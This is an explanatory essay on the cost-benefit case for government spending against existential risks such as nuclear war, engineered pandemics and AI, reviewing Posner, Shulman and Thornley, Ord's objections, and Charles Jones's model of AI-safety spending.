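# The case for reducing existential risk without longtermism

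## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

The case for reducing existential risk without longtermism is the argument that governments and individuals should do far more than they do now to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and disasters from artificial intelligence (AI), and that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify this. The best-known version relies on cost-benefit analysis, a test that a policy passes if its benefits, expressed in money, exceed its costs. American regulators already apply this test to car safety and air quality, and the argument's defenders apply it to events that could kill billions of people.

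An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. The distinction matters because a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Many of the probabilities in this debate come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at about 1 in 1,000.

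Longtermism is the view that safeguarding future generations is among the main moral tasks facing people today. Strong longtermism ranks this task above every other. The philosopher William MacAskill made this distinction in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, and was less willing to defend the strong form in public. Much of the appeal of both views comes from the number of people who could live in the future. MacAskill estimates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive now.

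Those numbers matter less to anyone who holds a person-affecting view, on which the non-existence of possible future people is not in itself a loss. MacAskill finds the view intuitive but rejects it. He argues that if creating a life of pure suffering would be bad for the person who lives it, then by symmetry the absence of a wonderful life is a loss. In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh explains that extinction is still terrible on a strict person-affecting view, because it harms everyone already alive. The argument for reducing existential risk without longtermism requires only this claim.

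### Pricing a life

Economists compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the monetary value of preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, for instance when they buy a safer car or accept lower wages for a safer job. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing the risk for all of them would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $10 million, so their VSL is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not what they would pay to avoid certain death.

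With a VSL in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments already pay millions of dollars for each death they expect a policy to prevent.
2. The chance of a catastrophe that kills billions of people is not negligible.
3. Governments can cut that chance at moderate cost.
4. So spending to cut it passes the test that governments apply to other spending.

The first premise describes current practice. The second and third are empirical, and most of the uncertainty sits in them.

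### Posner's *Catastrophe*

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, made an early version of this case in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which Shulman and Thornley cite as a precedent. Posner examined four risks: asteroid impacts, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines, a danger he thought would require decades of further scientific advance. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, reconstructs his calculations.

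Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to account for lost future lives, and multiplied by $50,000 a life. This precursor of the present-people argument therefore gave future people some weight; without the doubling, the figure is $300 trillion. The $50,000 is oddly low because Posner accepted the usual value of a statistical life, a few million dollars, but cut it a hundredfold for any risk of death below one in a million, partly on the ground that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive, and points out that people often overestimate tiny risks when the danger is unfamiliar or dreaded. The cut also has a perverse result. For a more likely asteroid strike that kills a quarter of humanity, or 1.5 billion people, Posner went back to $2 million a life and got a loss of $3 quadrillion, five times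 his figure for extinction.

Posner's main tool was what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the yearly budget for avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and took the result as the probability of disaster implied by the budget. An ordinary analysis works in the other direction, starting from a probability to work out how much to spend. If scientists think the true probability is much higher than the implied one, the budget is too small.

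Asteroids were his clearest example. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on the problem. Dividing that by a $600 trillion loss implies a yearly probability of about 1 in 150 million for a 10-kilometre asteroid, the size that would kill most or all people. Scientists expect one every 50 to 100 million years, so the budget looks roughly right. For an asteroid about two kilometres across, which would kill 1.5 billion people, the implied probability is about 1 in 750 million a year. The scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000, which makes the budget thousands of times too small. The budget also looks far too small for the 10-kilometre asteroid under a conventional VSL, because undoing the hundredfold cut lowers the implied probability to about 1 in 15 billion.

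The accelerator case was shakier. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a machine that collides heavy atomic nuclei. A few people feared that a collision might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert all the ordinary matter it touched and shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Risk assessors tried to set an upper limit on the probability by noting that the Moon, which has no shield against cosmic rays, has survived similar collisions throughout its existence. A team at CERN, the European laboratory, estimated no more than 1 in 500 million a year, and an early draft of Brookhaven's study gave 1 in 5 million.

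Posner chose a figure in between, 1 in 10 million. Over ten years of operation, with future losses discounted at 3% a year, the expected loss came to about $500 million. Before counting this risk, he had estimated that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million, so the risk turned that gain into a loss of $100 million. Parson shows that changing a single assumption can make the risk irrelevant to the decision. With CERN's bound, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth running. If its scientific benefits are worth $200 million a year instead of Posner's $250 million, it is not worth building even with no risk at all. A conventional VSL, by contrast, multiplies the expected loss by 40 to 100.

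Parson also found the inverse method itself flawed, because it compares total spending with total risk and ignores what an extra dollar would achieve. Suppose spending E a year leaves a probability P = k/E^a of a loss L, where k is a constant and the exponent a measures how strongly spending reduces the risk. Spending plus expected loss, E + P × L, is lowest when E/L = a × P. Posner's ratio E/L therefore matches the true probability at the best level of spending only if a equals 1, meaning that 1% more spending cuts the risk by about 1% of its current level. If no available measure works, the right budget is zero, however large the loss. If a cheap measure removes the risk entirely, the right budget may be far below what the ratio suggests.

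Posner reserved the method for comparing numbers that are far apart, where such errors matter less, but the numbers are not always far apart. He compared federal spending on climate change with the loss from abrupt, catastrophic warming and concluded that the government was spending too little. After correcting the spending figure and the timing, Parson got an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the range of expert estimates. He concluded that spending might be about right or might need to rise up to tenfold. In a talk reported by the American magazine Reason, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government spent $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Many people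 would guess a higher probability, but there is no measured frequency to check that guess against, as there is for asteroids.

Parson concluded that each of the four risks deserved more attention, but for reasons particular to each, and that the general framework was thin. The most important gap was in the third premise, because Posner had no estimate of what it would cost to reduce any of these risks by a given amount.

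### Shulman's calculation

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The argument starts with the amount US agencies will spend to save one American life, which is up to $4 million. At that rate, saving all 330 million or so Americans is worth about $1,300 trillion. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, which makes the expected loss about $220 trillion. Even a small cut of 1% of that risk, from 16.7% to 16.5%, would then be worth $2.2 trillion to the US government, without counting any value for foreigners or future generations. A cut of one full percentage point, to 15.7%, would be worth about $13 trillion.

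The calculation is rough, and its main omissions make the result too high. It counts a death in 90 years the same as a death today, whereas government analysts apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. It also holds the population fixed, although most Americans who would die in a catastrophe in the 2090s are not yet born, and an argument based on the interests of people alive today cannot include them.

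A simple correction shows roughly how large the error is. If the risk is the same in every year of the century, and the share of today's Americans still alive falls in a straight line to zero over 80 years, counting only those survivors reduces the $2.2 trillion to about $900 billion. A 3% discount rate then reduces it to about $450 billion, which is a fifth of the original figure but still a very large sum for a 1% cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley later avoided most of the difficulty by using the risk over a single decade, in which only 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of other causes.

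Ord's one-in-six estimate also doesn't quite fit the calculation, which assumes that every American dies. The estimate covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, but excludes a nuclear war that kills billions and from which humanity recovers. It could therefore be too high or too low for this calculation.

Shulman thought that cutting the risk by 1% would cost far less than $2.2 trillion if governments spent the money intelligently, and that the ratio of benefits to costs was probably more than 1,000 to 1. At that ratio, the cut would cost at most about $2.2 billion. The evidence on cost is thin. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, a very rough estimate by the research group AI Impacts, puts the yearly cost of reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. If this means 0.01 percentage points,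 and one year's spending is enough, the reduction is worth $130 billion on Shulman's undiscounted figures. The benefits would then be more than 100 times the cost at the low end of the range, but the cost would be about 27 times the benefits at the high end. The argument only requires a government to find individual projects near the low end and fund those first, which it could still do.

The same reasoning, which the economist Larry Summers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also promoted, has already helped NASA get money to search for asteroids on a collision course with Earth. Good Ventures' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* quotes Shulman's version, in which an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a million centuries, and preventing the ruin of civilisation is "probably worth more than one year of GDP". With world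 output near $100 trillion a year, that cautious minimum would justify spending only about $1 million a year on the very largest asteroids. The figure is much higher if we also value the lives lost and count smaller, more frequent strikes.

By 2022 Congress had raised funding for NASA's planetary defence work to $142.7 million a year, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022). That was $55 million more than the agency had requested and some 35 times the figure Posner used. The estimated danger, meanwhile, has shrunk. Parson gave a range of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from all impacts, while a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy considers the most authoritative it knows of, put the remaining risk at under 100 deaths a year. Better tracking probably explains much of the difference, because asteroids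 that astronomers have tracked and found harmless no longer count towards the expected toll. But asteroids are the easy case, because their frequency is measurable and a telescope is a well-understood purchase, neither of which is true of engineered pandemics or AI.

### Why governments have not acted on it

One objection to the ratio of 1,000 to 1 is that somebody would already have acted on such a good bargain. Shulman replies that voters seldom keep rare disasters in mind. Governments spend more on flood defences in the years after a great flood, then let the spending fall even though the yearly chance of a flood has not changed. COVID-19 caused more than 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion, and Shulman expects the failures that left countries unprepared for it to be worse for threats that nobody has yet lived through.

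The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar pattern in American election results. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), reports that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. This is good evidence that elected governments can pass up large returns for years. However, it comes from ordinary natural disasters, and a return of 15 to 1 is far below 1,000 to 1.

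Cost-benefit analysis has shaped American rules on cars and air quality but has rarely been applied to catastrophic risk. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes this mainly to government procedures and only secondarily to defects in the method. Leigh adds that because human survival is a global public good, every country gains when one pays for safer laboratories, so each has reason to wait for the others. This helps explain the neglect but doesn't excuse it. Shulman counts only American lives, and if his cost estimates are right, the United States would gain more than it spent even if no other country contributed.

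Shulman also explained in the interview why he was unenthusiastic about strong longtermism. In their later chapter, he and Thornley identify two weaknesses in the longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments. First, many citizens reject its premise that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Second, the argument "overshoots", because a government that accepted the premise would have to impose extreme costs on people alive now for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not tolerate. A case built on present lives avoids this problem because it recommends a measure only while the benefit to living people exceeds the cost to them.

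In a May 2026 lecture in Tasmania, Leigh, a serving minister, told economists that standard valuation methods support large spending to prevent extinction even when the unborn are given no weight. He himself finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value at all.

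## Does spending to prevent catastrophes pass a government's cost-benefit test?

Shulman's 2021 calculation put a value on survival but did not price a programme that would improve the odds. In their chapter, Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could fund over ten years, add up the cost, and estimate how much the measures would reduce the risk. They conclude that the benefits exceed the costs even on cautious assumptions. The arithmetic is simple and the prices are mostly official. The weak point is the estimated risk reduction, which rests only on their own judgement.

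### The calculation

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" begins with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of global catastrophe. If the risk is also the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, since 1 − (1 − 0.0185)^10 ≈ 17%. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

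The package of measures would cost about $320 billion over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion. The largest is ten years of the Biden administration's pandemic and biodefence plan ($176 billion), which includes better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. The next largest is a Nucleic Acid Observatory ($122 billion), a network that would test waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens. Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance would cost up to another $10 billion.

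Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of global catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of that, or 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
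4. If the government pays every cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a less cautious estimate is better, with the package cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Using the US Department of Transportation's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would then be $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

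Neither the 0.1 nor the 0.5 percentage-point figure comes from a model or data. To make the lower figure plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the package could fall only a little short of it and still fail the cost-benefit test. On the cautious assumptions, its costs exceed its benefits below 0.062 points, or about 1 world in 1,600. With the less cautious prices, it breaks even at 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000.

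The margin is also smaller if the government prices years of life instead of lives, as health agencies often do. At $100,000 for each year in good health, the cautious benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit is half that and the package as a whole fails the test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that analysts have not updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They think many of the individual measures would pass even at that figure.

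### What the official numbers are now

The official numbers have since changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, now gives a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

US discounting rules have moved the other way. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, lowered its default discount rate for regulations to 2% and dropped the 7% rate, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. In January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) told OMB to bring back its 2003 guidance, which uses both 3% and 7%. In April *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the budget director (Vought, 2025), restored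 the 1992 guidance for spending programmes. That guidance, *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (OMB, 1992), sets a base rate of 7% after inflation for public investments and tells analysts to focus on benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. The lower rates that OMB published in March 2026 (OMB, 2026) do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

So the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley chose as a cautious extreme is once again the official starting point. The table shows how this rate affects their results. The last row and the break-even figures come from applying their method to the numbers above, without adjusting the package's cost for inflation.

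| Case | Cut in risk (points) | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Break-even cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | $7m | 7% | $646bn | 1.6 | 0.062 |
| Cautious, only Americans alive today | 0.1 | $7m | 7% | $517bn | 1.3 | 0.077 |
| Less cautious | 0.5 | $11.8m | 3% | $8.05tn | 20 | 0.025 |
| 2026 official values | 0.1 | $14.2m | 7% | $1.31tn | 3.3 | 0.031 |

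In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its old method had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented" and would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation.

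The EPA's decision covers two pollutants, and other agencies still use a VSL. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had been counting children's lives double, but in February 2026 it went back to a single value for people of all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The EPA's reasoning is still a problem for the catastrophe argument. Researchers have far better evidence on deaths from fine particles than on deaths from engineered pandemics, so an agency that finds the particle estimates too uncertain to price would be unlikely to put a dollar value on preventing pandemic deaths.

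### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose estimates are the source of the 17%, read a draft of the chapter and doubted that the calculation was strong enough to secure adequate funding. He and Thornley discussed this in writing.

Ord pointed out that the argument doesn't work for smaller countries. The United Kingdom has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about £2 million, which Ord took to be about a fifth of the American figure, so the ratio of benefits to costs is about 25 times lower. Ord's estimate of a fifth fits the $11.8 million VSL better than the $7 million one, but the spending fails the test with either. In the cautious calculation, 67 million people at £2 million each give a benefit of around $50 billion, an eighth of the cost. Even the less cautious ratio of 20 falls to 0.8 when divided by 25.

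Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. In the chapter, he and Shulman give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. In Cass Sunstein's account, it succeeded because American analysts found that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would be worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and more so if others joined. That precedent supports American action more than British action, since the UK could not justify this package alone.

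Ord also objected to judging the package as a whole. Cost-benefit analysis should test each extra dollar, and if the average dollar only just passes, some dollars probably fail. This is a serious worry here because AI accounts for 10 of the 18 points in Ord's three estimates but gets about 3% of the money, while engineered pandemics account for 3 points and get over 90%. A few billion dollars of AI safety work could be producing most of the benefit while the observatory costs more than it is worth.

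Thornley accepted that a fuller analysis would have to deal with this, and thought each measure would plausibly pass under more realistic, less cautious assumptions. In response, he added a calculation using these to the chapter. The chapter also has a better answer for the pandemic measures, which can pass even if they prevent no global catastrophe. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a yearly risk of 1%. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost. The 20% cut is another judgement, but the frequency comes from history.

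Ord also objected that analysts usually frown on letting speculative estimates drive a large funding decision. He thought that even if the package was marginally worth funding, it would not be a high priority for a government with limited attention. Thornley agreed that the speculation was a major problem, but noted that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. It is hard to know whether these estimates are unbiased, because nobody has a record of preventing global catastrophes to compare them with.

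### Can a VSL be used for a catastrophe?

*The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020), which applied estimates of the value of a statistical life to COVID-19, notes that the studies behind these estimates look at changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and that it is unclear whether the results extend to much larger changes. The amount people will pay to remove a risk rises in proportion to the risk only while the risk is small. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) puts the usual limit at about 1 in 1,000. Above that, people start to run out of money, so they pay less for each unit of risk removed. If they are instead paid to accept the risk, they demand more for each unit.

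This objection is serious when a VSL is multiplied by the whole population, as Shulman did in 2021. The resulting $1,300 trillion is several times everything Americans own, so they could never pay it. The objection matters much less for the cautious version of the later calculation, in which each American's risk falls by about 1 in 1,800. That reduction is small enough for willingness to pay to remain proportional to it. The package costs about $1,200 per person, or $120 a year for ten years. Most people can afford that, so the question is whether the reduction is worth that much to the average American.

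The ratio of 20 is less secure. It assumes that each American would pay about $24,000 today, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four, for a reduction in risk of roughly 1 in 360. Many families could not raise that much, so the true ratio is probably lower. The package would still pass if a 0.5-point cut is realistic, because it costs only a twentieth of the assumed amount.

Other writers think that VSLs undervalue mass death. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and suggest the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plague. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that N deaths cost society at least N times as much as one death. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of particle accelerators,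 rejects Richard Posner's practice of assigning lives a lower value when the risk is tiny, because the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. That is a good reply to Posner, but it doesn't justify using the same VSL for large risks.

Large projects also compete for the same wealth. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one alone exceeds the cost. Suppose people would permanently give up 25% of their consumption to avert any one of four similar catastrophes, and averting each costs 20%. Their model, with a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value (a risk-aversion parameter of 2), implies that averting one is worthwhile, averting a second adds nothing, and averting all four leaves people worse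 off than averting none. Each sacrifice makes people poorer, so the next one hurts more. The best choice also depends on how averse people are to risk and how patient they are, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates.

The effect is strong when projects take a large share of national income. It hardly matters for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would take under 0.2% of American output a year, but it would matter for the far larger programmes that some longtermist arguments seem to support.

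The economist Martin Weitzman raised another difficulty in his work on climate change. He showed that the expected loss can grow without limit when a risk is "fat-tailed", meaning that the probability of ever worse outcomes falls only slowly. The answer then depends on the cap the analyst puts on the worst case. Shulman and Thornley's method caps the loss by counting no more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) for each American life. This keeps the total finite, but makes the result depend almost entirely on the probability of the catastrophe.

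### How large is the risk?

The 17% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it treats every existential catastrophe from AI as killing at least 5 billion people, although some of the outcomes Ord counts would leave people alive but permanently without power. It also uses his 5% for nuclear war, where Shulman and Thornley's own estimate is about 3%, and assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would starve billions. It could be too low because it leaves out engineered pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. Ord's figure for AI also assumes only a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. Progress since 2020 has made that look far too slow, so spreading the AI risk evenly over ten decades probably puts too little of it in this decade.

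Other forecasters give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 9%. The median specialist gave 6% and 20%. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people falls between those two events in severity, so the superforecasters' estimate for it should be between 1% and 9%.

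Whether the package passes the test at these risk estimates depends on how much of the risk it removes. The cautious calculation assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which is about 5% of the risk Shulman and Thornley use for the decade. If the package removes the same share of a smaller risk, it fails the test once the risk for the century is below about 11%, and the superforecasters' whole range is below that. In the less cautious calculation, the package removes 27% of the risk and passes the test down to a risk of about 0.9% a century.

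The philosopher David Thorstad is also sceptical of Ord's estimates, and argues that the published evidence for high risks from engineered pandemics and AI is thin. His best-known argument is that if the risk stays high for many centuries, averting a catastrophe now gains humanity little, because another will probably follow. This reduces the value of the far future, but it doesn't affect the case based on people alive today, who benefit from surviving the next decade whatever happens in later centuries.

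### Why not use the longtermist argument?

The longtermist case may be less sensitive to these inputs than the cost-benefit case, since a vast future population makes almost any reduction in risk worth buying. But Shulman and Thornley say that, for the same reason, it justifies too much. A government that followed it would have reason to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and to cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable".

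They also argue that going beyond a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more. The best measures for reducing that risk, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, are also cheap ways to save people alive now, so a cost-benefit policy would fund them anyway. Further measures would add less because their effects overlap with those of measures already funded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a pathogen observatory would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but if the observatory already existed, safer research would cut it by only 0.25.

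The example shows how returns can diminish, but not how fast. If governments using the cost-benefit test fund less than Shulman and Thornley expect, more of the best measures will go unfunded. Ord worries about this and thinks the gap between the two policies is wider than Shulman and Thornley suggest, particularly outside the United States.

Ord also disputed the overshoot argument. He argued that someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on the sacrifices a state may demand, just as people who value foreigners equally don't want their government to give everything away. In *The Precipice*, he suggested raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, with a longer-term target of perhaps 1% of world output, which would not be ruinous. Thornley replied that only the best-known longtermist argument, based on the enormous number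 of possible future lives, overshoots. He objected to the more moderate arguments because they don't specify how much risk reduction a government should demand for each $1 billion.

Ord and Thornley also disagreed about the word "unacceptable". Ord said that extreme policies would be infeasible, but that leaders could act on moral grounds ahead of public opinion without being undemocratic, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley did not object to advocacy for future generations, but he thought it would be wrong, not just impractical, for a government to impose costs far beyond what citizens are willing to bear.

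Citizens' willingness to pay can include moral concern, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermism can enter cost-benefit analysis this way. They call what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments their altruistic willingness to pay, and follow Cass Sunstein and the law professor Eric Posner in arguing that the analysis should count it. The US Department of Justice has set some precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

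Refuges, large shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Refuges would be the main use of this money, and Shulman and Thornley consider it enough for extensive ones. The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result, but they cite evidence that opinion can shift. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

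Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit, and to raise spending further only by persuading citizens to care more. Ord thought that cost-benefit arguments bore or repel many voters, and that appeals to future generations often work better. Thornley did not object to using such appeals to win support for measures that pass the test, and Ord concluded that he and Thornley disagreed only slightly.

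## How much would it justify spending on AI risk in particular?

Shulman and Thornley would spend only about 3% of their package on AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who considers AI alone, supports a far larger budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He argues that the United States should probably spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk over the next decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

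He starts by calculating that, at a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years and the spending would remove the whole risk, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back their own economic activity, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He gives the comparison limited weight, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves directly, whereas spending on AI safety spreads its benefit over everyone.

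### Jones's model

In the model, an average person divides their income between consumption and AI safety for T years. At the end of that time there is a single chance that AI kills everyone. If people spend a share s of GDP on safety each year, the remaining risk is:

risk = R × [1 − f + f × (1 − q)^(sT)]

- R is the risk with no spending, 1% in the main case.
- f is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, one half in the main case.
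- q is the fraction of the removable risk that one entire year's GDP would remove, also one half.
- T is ten years in the main case.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar of consumption given up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). He also assumes that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, so the model's best level of spending never exceeds what people have, whereas a VSL multiplied by a large risk can.

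His condition for the best budget resembles Parson's correction of Posner. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the risk, times the value of life, times the percentage by which 1% more spending cuts the risk. If the risk is 1%, a life is worth 180 years of consumption, and 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, the ratio is 1.8%.

The full model puts optimal spending much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year in the main case, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the starting risk or the value of life is half as large, to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

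Because nobody knows these values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Zero is best when the risk is so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar buys too little safety. In the main case, the best share falls to zero if spending is five times less effective.

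Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an adult today. This raises the best share to 29.5% in the main case and the average across simulations to 18.4%.

### An error in the costs

These shares are too high for the risks Jones assumes. By his figures, removing all the removable risk in the main case is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet the supposed optimum costs 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year.

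Counting the cost of all ten years reduces the optimal share in the main case to zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The 15.8% then becomes the optimal share for a starting risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Very large budgets are therefore still justified for anyone who accepts those estimates, but not at the 1% that Jones treats as conservative. At 1%, including his one future generation raises the corrected optimum from zero to about 2.7% of GDP, so the answer depends on whether future people count, which is the question he wanted to avoid.

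The model may also greatly underestimate how much spending can reduce the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of at least 0.1 points from $400 billion, which is more than 20 times as much per dollar. Neither figure comes from data, but Jones extrapolates from an imagined, enormous programme down to small budgets, which leaves out any unusually cheap projects that a government could fund first.

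The test is much easier to pass for those projects. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over a decade would cost each American about $30. At a VSL of $10 million, that spending is justified if it cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 330,000.

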